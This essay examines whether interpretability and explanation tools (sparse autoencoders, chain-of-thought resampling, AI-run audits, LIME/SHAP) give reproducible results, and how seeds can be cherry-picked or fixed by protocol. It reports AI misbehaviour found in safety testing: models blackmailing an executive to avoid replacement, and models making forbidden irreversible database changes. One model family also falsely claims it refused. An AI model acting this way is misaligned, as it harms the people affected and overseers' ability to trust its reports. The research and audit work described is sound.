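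The paper argues that stricter thresholds, which solved the problem in the salmon study, won't be enough for AI. For many common questions, more than one explanation fits even a complete record of what the model computed. The paper therefore recommends that researchers treat a claim about a model's workings as a statistical claim about cause and effect, and test it against alternatives. A useful first test is to run the tool on a network with random weights. If it finds an equally convincing circuit there, the circuit it found in the trained network is weak evidence of how that network works, even if the tool returns the same circuit every time.

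The planted pathways give a more direct example of a stable error. Liu and Chen trained DAS to switch a model's answer between "he" and "she" while the pathways were present. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successes on each model got most of their effect from the pathways, which the model never uses on ordinary prompts. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment with other seeds gave 92% to 96%. A researcher who checked only whether reruns agreed would have become more confident in a false account of how the model represents gender.

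Liu and Chen largely fixed this on GPT-2 by adding a penalty for pushing the model into internal states that don't occur on ordinary prompts. The share of successes that depended mainly on the pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Nobody knows how common such pathways are in unaltered models. Liu and Chen found signs of them in at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions on these models. But their test detects units that leave their normal range, and when they planted pathways that kept every unit within that range, it detected at most 2.6% of the false successes.

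## Can a safety audit of a language model be repeated?

Suppose a team of auditors reports that a language model has an internal feature for deception and that the feature was inactive throughout their tests. A regulator asks a second team to check. If the first team shares its tools and transcripts, the second can repeat the test on the same text and get the same result, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Reproducing the result from a written record is much harder. The second team has to train its own tool for reading the model, let the model write new text and, in many audits, have another AI system conduct the conversations, and all three steps involve chance.

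### How a sparse autoencoder reads a model

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. In GPT-2 small the list has 768 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token:

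$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's list of numbers, $z$ holds the strength of each feature, and $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $h$ from the features. The function $\sigma$ keeps most features at zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each feature's learned direction is the pattern it adds to $\hat h$ when active.

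The features come without names. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and chooses a description, such as "deception".

SAE training starts from random weights, and many different sets of features can reconstruct the model's activity about equally well, so the seed can determine which set the SAE finds. In an early test, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds at several layers and described its training as robust to the choice of seed.

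Paulo and Belrose (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the directions matched as closely as possible overall. They measured the match by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

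Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs shared just 30% of their 131,000 features.

Some of the features that only one seed found were easy to describe. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of predicting the feature's activity. The closest feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to odd characters inside longer words. A team that trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect it was missing the first feature.

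Paulo and Belrose attribute the earlier, more reassuring results partly to smaller SAEs and partly to an older design, ReLU. ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and penalise activity instead of fixing the number of active features. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was higher with this design and fell as SAEs grew. A shared seed can also make SAEs look more consistent than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so features that match between two of those SAEs might not match if the seeds differed.

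### Ninety-six SAEs on one model

Two seeds show whether a feature reappeared once. To estimate how often it reappears, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and saw a billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7:

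$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell in between.

The average of 0.75 is also the share of features that one SAE would typically have in common with another, so it can be compared with the 42% and 30% above. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, a smaller SAE and a looser test, which compared only the decoder directions. Their figure may not hold for an audit of a much larger model with a much larger SAE.

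Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable or unstable features and measured how much worse the SAE rebuilt GPT-2's activity, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from that rebuilt activity. They switched off four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often and more weakly. Even so, removing the stable features did far more damage on both measures.

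Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

That is mildly encouraging for a deception feature, which should depend more on meaning than on spelling. But deception is rare in ordinary text, and rare features tend to be less stable. In the GPT-2 study, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The small effect of unstable features is also an average over ordinary text, so a feature that mattered only in the few conversations where a model deceives someone would hardly change it.

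Longer training helped only up to a point. The unstable share fell as the number of training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, but levelled off at about 8%. The design of the SAE made more difference:

| Design | Features active at a time | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
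| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. With 93 active features, it rebuilt the activity as well as TopK did with 80, but had a third as many unstable features. ReLU was the most stable but the least accurate.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE. They pooled the features of SAEs trained with several different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often, and trained briefly from there. The result was nearly as accurate as an ordinary SAE. The first team could do the same before looking for deception, but it would have to train several SAEs.

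### Different directions in the same space

An unstable feature is not necessarily noise. The unstable features from two SAEs occupied much the same part of GPT-2's activation space, although few individual directions matched. The SAEs seem to divide the same region differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 100 features in a space of 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself. This shows that crowding in a small space is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

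An invented example shows how this could reverse the auditors' finding. In some plane of the model's activity, the first team's SAE has features pointing north and east, and the second team's has features pointing north-east and north-west. On one sentence, the activity points due north. The first team's east feature reads zero. To represent the same activity, the second SAE has to use both its features, each at 0.71 of the activity's strength. East and north-east are 45 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.71, so the usual rule would count them as the same feature. If both teams had labelled them "deception", one would report that the feature was inactive and the other that it was active. (Real SAEs also have thresholds and thousands of competing features, but those don't remove the problem.)

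The teams could avoid the disagreement by measuring activity in the whole plane, which doesn't depend on how an SAE divides it. That would be difficult in GPT-2 because its unstable features fill the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so almost any sentence would probably produce some activity there. The auditors would first have to find a much smaller region related to deception.

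A feature can also be inactive when the thing it describes is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes one way this happens, called feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Similarly, a general deception feature might stay inactive while the model falsely denies having read a file, because the SAE has a narrower feature for false denials.

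The auditors' claim that the feature was inactive is therefore weaker than a claim that it was active. An active feature with a well-tested label is evidence of something in the model, whether or not another SAE contains it, but an inactive feature is evidence of absence only if no other feature could have carried the same information. According to Paulo and Belrose, some researchers had hoped SAEs would be complete in this way, listing every feature in a model so that people could check, for example, that it would never lie.

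### Plausible labels on random networks

Even a feature with a convincing label may give auditors little evidence of what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies that had random weights and so had learned nothing from text.

A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature. To test a description, the researchers gave the model passages with certain words marked and asked which marks showed where the feature was active. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The test did detect a complete lack of structure, since the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random list of numbers.

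The random networks' features were simpler. Most responded to one token or a handful, and unlike the trained network's features, they didn't become more varied in later layers. A random network can represent different words differently without having learned what they mean, and that is enough for an SAE to find a feature for the word "lie". The feature's description could score very well, and an auditor who saw only the score might mistake it for a feature that tracks lying.

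Training several SAEs helps expose this problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had high-scoring descriptions. If the first team's deception feature reappears in SAEs trained with other seeds, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. The team would still need to show that the feature responds to deception and not just to words about deception.

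### One chain of thought is one draw

The SAE analyzes the model's activity as the model processes text, so its output depends on what the model writes. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They select each token at random, using probabilities they compute, and an early token can change everything that follows.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain of thought is therefore a poor basis for explaining a model. It is one draw from a large number of possible chains, and a sentence in it may have had no effect on the outcome. To find out whether it did, they keep the text before the sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the results. The basic measure follows the same group's earlier *Thought Anchors* (2025), which looked for the sentences that matter most in a chain of reasoning.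 For a sentence $S_i$ the steps are:

1. Keep sentences $S_1$ to $S_{i-1}$ and let the model write the rest 100 times.
2. Select the continuations in which the new sentence at position $i$ means something different from $S_i$.
3. Compare the outcomes of those continuations with the outcomes when $S_i$ is present:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{KL}\big[\,p(\text{outcome}\mid S_i \text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(\text{outcome}\mid S_i \text{ present})\,\big]$$

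$D_{KL}$ is zero if the two sets of outcomes are identical. It would be 0.18 if replacing a sentence lowered the rate of blackmail from 60% to 30%, and about 0.002 if the rate fell only to 57%.

Models often repeat an idea that a researcher has removed. If the model drops "I must protect myself" from the third sentence but writes it in the fifth, the comparison will understate the idea's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until nothing with a similar meaning appears later in the text. The number of attempts this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only the continuations without the idea.

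Researchers applied this approach to a well-known test in which a model faces replacement and learns of an executive's affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair, and their reasoning often mentions their own survival. Someone who reads one such chain of thought would naturally conclude that the model blackmailed the executive to save itself.

Macar and colleagues took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed what the models did, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as a proposal to email the executive, had more effect.

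The experiment shows that the sentences about survival had little effect, but it doesn't show that self-preservation played no part. A model could have a tendency to protect itself that affects its plans without appearing in the text, and resampling the text would leave that tendency in place. Testing for it would require examining the model's internal activity or changing the scenario, such as by removing the threat of replacement.

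Resampling also gave different results from editing the text by hand, which is simpler. Sentences that researchers wrote to discourage blackmail, or copied from other chains, usually had little effect on its rate. When the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were larger, and some interventions eliminated blackmail. The immediate effects were more similar, as the model's next few words showed a change of plan after 65% of the handwritten insertions and 67% of the resampled ones. So the model often responded to a handwritten sentence and then returned to its earlier plan.

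Many draws can also reveal an influence that no single chain mentions. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. Macar and colleagues selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, one chain that never mentioned it. They gave the model the first part of each chain, without the hint, and let it finish 100 times. The longer this part was, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. A single transcript also couldn't show that the hint made the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, 30% less common across all the chains.

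### Setting the temperature to zero

An auditor might try to avoid this resampling by fixing the seed or the temperature. The temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. If the model gives token $i$ the score $l_i$, that token's probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{l_i/T}$. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 69% and 31%. At 0 the model always picks the first token, so text that begins with the second never appears.

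With either choice, the audit examines one path instead of the model's overall behavior. Suppose a model deceives the user in 20% of conversations at the temperature its customers use, and the first team's feature is active only in those. A transcript made with a randomly chosen seed has an 80% chance of containing no deception. If it contains none, every run with that seed will show an inactive feature, and the agreement between runs will provide no evidence about the conversations in which the model deceives the user.

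Temperature 0 can also change how well a model performs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested models as agents that repair real software, on a benchmark of 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 did equally well at 0.2 and 0. An auditor who tests a model at temperature 0 may be measuring behaviour quite different from what customers will see at temperature 1.

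Temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text either. A server may group requests differently from run to run, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions.

Using the same text still lets a second team check whether the first team took its reading correctly. If the first team saves its transcripts, the second can run them through the model again and see whether the SAE really read zero. This check doesn't tell the second team anything about conversations the first team didn't have.

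### AI systems as auditors

The model's output also depends on who is questioning it. Developers increasingly use another AI system, the auditor, to question the model they are testing, called the target. A third system, the judge, scores the conversation. The auditor's questions vary from run to run, so the target gets a different test each time, and the judge may score similar answers differently.

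In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured this variation with a tool called SimpleAudit. They used eight scenarios about safety and law in Norway. The judge grades the target in each scenario from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the tool converts the average grade to a score from 0 to 100. They tested ordinary models and versions from which researchers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and ran every combination ten times.

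For the ordinary models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by a mean of 8.3 points. With nine runs, the gap fell to 0.9 points, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores settle to within about a point by the tenth run.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. Leaving out one run moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, so a distance of 8.3 points produces a gap of only 0.9. The gap would be just as small relative to that distance however noisy the runs were. If single runs typically miss by 8.3 points, the square-root rule implies that a ten-run average typically misses the long-run value by about 2.8 points, and that two teams with ten fresh runs each would typically differ by about 4 points. Ten runs are much better than one, but they can't reliably separate two models whose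 scores differ by 5 points, the lower end of the differences that Gautam and colleagues want to interpret.

Changing the auditor or the judge can affect the scores as much as rerunning them. In a statistical breakdown of the scores, the target had the largest effect, at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (the effects don't have to add up to 1). When the researchers added GPT-5 as a possible auditor and judge, the auditor's effect rose to 0.39, close to the target's 0.46. Stronger auditors drew out more failures. The smallest judge gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had graded as severe. Gautam and colleagues conclude that a score holds only for a stated set of scenarios, instructions, auditor, judge and settings.

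In the much larger coding study, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs, from ten attempts at all 500 tasks in each of 12 set-ups. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where one model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Each score is an average over 500 tasks, which evens out much of the randomness in individual tasks. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 53% at least once but only 16% every time. An audit with eight scenarios evens out far less of this randomness, which probably helps explain the 8.3 points.

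An average score also isn't much use when the concern is a rare but serious action. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models access to simulated business databases and compared the data before and after each run. Khurdi defined damage as an irreversible change that the task did not authorise, such as making a system change without the approval of the company's review board. In 2,128 runs, some models did damage on some tasks, but none of the held-out models used to confirm the finding did so on every run of a task.

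For the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during the study's development, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. The figure was 58% for five combinations from the held-out models, but Khurdi considers five too few to confirm the result. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs of that task, so a single run would have missed it 84% of the time. One family of models made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused. A judge that read only the transcript would have scored those runs as safe.

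These figures come from scored tests. They show how much a model's behaviour can vary, but not how much the output of an SAE or any other explanation tool changes between runs. The second team's result depends on both. Suppose its SAE has a 75% chance of containing the deception feature, the auditor raises a certain topic in half of its conversations, and the model deceives the user in 20% of those. If the feature is active whenever the model deceives, one conversation has a 7.5% chance of showing it. Twenty conversations raise the chance to 66%. Thousands would bring it close to 75%, but the team would have to train another SAE to get past that, because every conversation uses the same one.

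### What Anthropic publishes at release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses all these kinds of evidence when it releases a model and publishes them in a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic released one card in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model. In the card's summary, it states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. It adds that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them.

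This is a claim that something was present inside the model, so it doesn't require a complete list of features, but it does depend on the label being right. A feature that responds to the idea of breaking rules could be active because the model recognises that it is breaking one, or because the surrounding text is about rules. The summary sentence doesn't include the number of transcripts behind the finding, or whether a tool with another seed would give the same result.

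Changing a model's internal signals can provide stronger evidence than labelling them. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes how Anthropic looked inside an earlier Mythos model for signs of awareness that it was being tested, even when its text didn't mention this. Anthropic then suppressed those signals to see whether the model behaved differently. A change in behaviour would show that the signals affect it, even if their label is wrong. The result is ambiguous if behaviour stays the same, because the model may represent the same awareness in other directions that the intervention left alone.

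In the launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that its automated, AI-run assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't give the number of reruns or a margin of error in that paragraph, and refers readers to the system card for details. Without a margin of error, readers can't tell how large a difference would still count as similar.

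Barez and colleagues note that few research papers comparing SAE designs have rigorously checked whether the differences they report are larger than those between training runs of the same design with different random seeds.

By November 2026, the card for Mythos 5.2 had sections on an automated behavioural audit, the model's internal activity and how far the model can control its own chain of thought. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to how Anthropic turns such evidence into a risk rating. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but calls the ratings "a function of vibes" and asks what result in the biology tests would have triggered a higher one. If a developer doesn't state this in advance, a second team could rerun every test and get the same scores, but still not know whether it should reach the same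 conclusion.

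## Who should choose the seed when interests conflict?

A second team that reruns an audit can check the run the first team reported, but not any runs the first team threw away. This matters little when both teams want the same thing. But a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that nobody can use against it, while the applicant wants one that could support an appeal. If the explainer is random, the bank can run it several times and send the result it likes best.

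### Picking the best of ten runs

Suppose a bank would rather not tell an applicant that her age counted against her. Age is in the explainer's top three in 80% of runs and missing from the other 20%. If the bank tries ten seeds, the chance that age appears every time is $0.8^{10}$, so the chance of getting at least one list without it is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

| Share of runs that omit age | One seed | Ten seeds | Fifty seeds |
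|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Hwang and colleagues reported that KernelSHAP takes roughly ten seconds per run, so the bank could try ten seeds in less than two minutes. If it recorded only one seed in its file, a regulator who reran the tool with that seed would get the same list and see no sign of the other nine runs.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether an auditor could notice such selection. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Their tool swaps random features until the decision flips, and they ran it on census data with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They then repeated every run without letting the tool change sensitive features,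 as a company might to hide that those features mattered.

In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the explanations with the ban needed fewer changes on average than those without it, which made them better. Changing the seed often affected quality as much as the ban did, so an auditor who looked only at quality would have little evidence of the ban. Access to the code helps, but not always. In one example, an auditor with the full code found nothing wrong in the first ten cases and needed 100 cases to find eight suspicious ones.

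### Choosing settings instead of seeds

Even with a deterministic explainer, which has no seed, the bank can still choose the settings. With integrated gradients, for instance, a different baseline can change which feature gets the most credit. A bank that tries ten reasonable baselines has ten repeatable explanations to choose from.

The bank has the same freedom when it chooses the background data. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the risk of anyone under 25. If half the people in the background are under 25, the exact Shapley value of age for a young applicant is 0.2 minus the background's average of 0.1, or 0.1. If the bank uses only people under 25 as the background, the value is zero, because replacing one young person's age with another's doesn't change the predicted risk. The bank could defend this choice as a way to compare young applicants with their peers. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail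 to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar case in which changing the background moves almost all the credit from one feature to another.

The bank can also choose among models. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) trained a standard random forest on each of 23 datasets and noted its most important feature. They then ran an automated search for an hour to find more accurate models in which that feature was no longer in the top three. The search found none for about a third of the datasets. For another third, the feature was outside the top three in nearly all the more accurate models, so a company could drop it from its explanation while improving accuracy.

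### Tests known in advance

A regulator could stop banks from searching for a convenient seed by making them all use the same published one. It could also set the explainer's settings and background data. But a bank would then know which altered inputs the explainer would use, and could keep adjusting its model until the explanations on those inputs looked good.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem for tests of accuracy and fairness. A company that knew the test data could produce a model that scored over 99% on it and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Six of the nine published certification schemes reviewed in the paper were at least partly vulnerable to this, even though their cryptography was sound. The paper did not test explainers, but a published seed gives a company the same kind of advance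 knowledge.

Their remedy is to have the company commit to a model before the auditor draws the test data. The company then proves how that model performs on the data. With 10,000 fresh cases, an auditor who wants an error rate of 5% could pass any model that has an error rate of 7% or lower on them. A model with a true error rate above 9% would then have less than a 0.1% chance of passing.

### A seed that neither side controls

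Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply the same order of events to LIME. Their method relies on two cryptographic tools.

To commit to a model, the bank computes a short string from it and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the prover writes the calculation as a set of equations covering every intermediate value, then must answer random challenges about those equations. A prover whose values don't satisfy the equations will almost certainly fail.

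ExpProof combines these tools as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model and another to a secret random number. The settings are either public or committed too.
2. The applicant sends her application and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two numbers to get a key. A public function turns the key into a long series of random-looking numbers, which determine LIME's altered inputs.
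4. The bank runs the model on those inputs, fits LIME's formula and sends the applicant the decision, the explanation and a proof.
5. The applicant's computer checks the proof. It shows that the altered inputs came from the key, that the committed model produced all the outputs, and that the formula is close to the best fit.

The addition in step 3 prevents either side from choosing the key. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99 and wrap around after 99. If the bank has committed to 37 and the applicant sends 85, the key is 22. The bank can't change its 37 after seeing the 85, and the applicant can't aim for a particular key because she doesn't know the 37. If either number is random and secret until the other is fixed, every key is equally likely. The numbers used in practice are far too large to guess.

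The protocol also needs rules against repeated draws. A bank that disliked a result could claim that its computer had crashed and ask for a new number. The applicant should resend her old number instead, which produces the same key. She could also apply ten times with ten numbers and use the most damaging list in her appeal. Allowing only one number per application would prevent both tactics.

### What the proof costs and covers

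Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on neural networks with two layers of 16 units and on forests of five or six trees, with 300 altered inputs per explanation. They also tested BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes, then explains the model there. The table shows average resource use for the version they recommend.

| Explainer and model | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
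|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, neural network | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| LIME, random forest | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| BorderLIME, neural network | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
| BorderLIME, random forest | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

For the neural networks, every version of ordinary LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to verify, and the largest proof was about 13 KB. A bank could therefore produce a proof for every refusal, and the applicant could check it on a phone.

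The applicant gets a run that the bank could neither predict nor select, but it is still a single random draw. If age is missing from 20% of runs, one in five applicants like her will get a list without it by chance. ExpProof only stops the bank from raising that chance to 89% by choosing the run. It also uses 300 altered inputs instead of LIME's usual 5,000, which makes the sampling error about four times as large, and using more inputs would make the proof require more computation.

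The proof shows only that LIME's formula is close to the best straight-line fit, not that the explanation is faithful. The bank can also try many settings on past applicants before it commits to the one that hides age most often, so someone else should choose the settings. Researchers have shown that a company can even build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a proof of how the company trained the model.

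No one has shown that the method works for frontier models, although proofs about language models have become much cheaper. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a 32-billion-parameter model produced a given 4,096-token text. The proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs about 6 cents. The model's random choices depend on a number from the client, so the company can't keep redrawing the answer until it gets one it likes.

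At that rate, the 300 model runs for one LIME explanation of a text that long would take nearly eight hours and cost about $19, not counting any proof that the formula fits. Solberg's proofs also reveal some information about the model, so they suit models whose weights are already public. They cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and its most likely next token matches the original's 86% of the time. Solberg describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters but doesn't check the random choices.

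### Simpler arrangements

If the bank gives an auditor a copy of its model, the auditor can provide much of this protection without a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor can freeze the copy, draw a seed and run the explainer. The bank can't prepare for the seed, and anyone with the same copy can repeat the run. The proof is useful mainly when the bank won't show its model to the person checking.

If nobody trusts the auditor either, the seed can come from a public source. The bank could freeze its model on Friday and combine Saturday's lottery numbers with each application's reference number. The parties would have to agree beforehand on which draw to use and how to turn it into a seed.

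This also works with a deterministic explainer. The lottery numbers could select the background rows, and the tool could then compute exact Shapley values using them. The bank couldn't predict which rows would be chosen, and everyone who repeated the calculation would get the same answer.

Hinns and colleagues recommend setting the seeds by policy where randomness is unavoidable, for example by declaring a set in advance and combining the results. If the bank must run ten seeds and report every feature that ranks in the top three in at least half of the runs, the chance that it omits age falls to about 0.6%. Drawing the ten seeds after the model is frozen would also stop the bank from adjusting the model to suit them.

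### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues think explaining a decision after the fact can't work between opponents, however carefully someone draws the seed. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so many methods, settings and backgrounds are defensible. The company will pick the ones that suit it, and an examiner has no correct explanation to check the result against. On one medical dataset, the explanations of a 96% accurate model were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

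They add that an examiner has to query the model to check whether explanations match it. With that access, the examiner can ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. Someone who suspects age discrimination could take 10,000 applications, change only the ages and count how many decisions change.

In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, so they aren't always redundant. The paper leaves incorrect explanations to future work, and ExpProof could help by proving that the company didn't invent its explanations. Without such a proof, they are difficult to check. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that testing a company's explanations for consistency can take an enormous number of queries when the model has many features.

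ExpProof also helps people who can't query the model. A refused applicant has only one decision and one explanation, and can't run 10,000 tests. ExpProof at least lets her check that the bank ran the agreed method on the agreed model.

She may still learn little from the result. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that explanations from several common methods, including SHAP on decision trees of any depth, don't substantially narrow down how a model could behave beyond what the decision itself reveals. An explanation becomes informative if the company also guarantees that the model is simple, or that the explanation holds for everyone whose data falls within a stated range of the applicant's. ExpProof guarantees neither, so Bordt and colleagues' objection still applies on this point.

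## What should auditors require?

An auditor who has proof that a bank ran the agreed explainer on the agreed model still has to decide how many runs to ask for and how much variation to accept. The European Union's AI Act includes a right to an explanation, but as of late 2026 it neither requires explainers to be deterministic nor sets a threshold for stability.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's rules on explanations mostly concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's credit. Article 13 requires companies that build such systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as banks, to interpret the output and use it appropriately (quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page). Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation, which Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) summarise in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI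 Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* as covering the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability.

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone affected by a decision, like Alice, can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

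None of these provisions mentions seeds, reruns or agreement between explanations. A bank could try to comply using a random explainer, a deterministic one or perhaps none. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) notes a dispute over whether the Act requires explanation methods.

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 11 and 13, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

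Article 86 is in a chapter that the regulation didn't postpone, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. Two other provisions may limit it. The regulation did postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk, and the Act covers a high-risk system that was in use before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't cover its existing credit model.

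Sovrano and colleagues read Articles 11, 13 and 86 as all requiring stability, although the word doesn't appear in them. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on stability and six other properties. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. LIME got 1 for stability and SHAP got 4.

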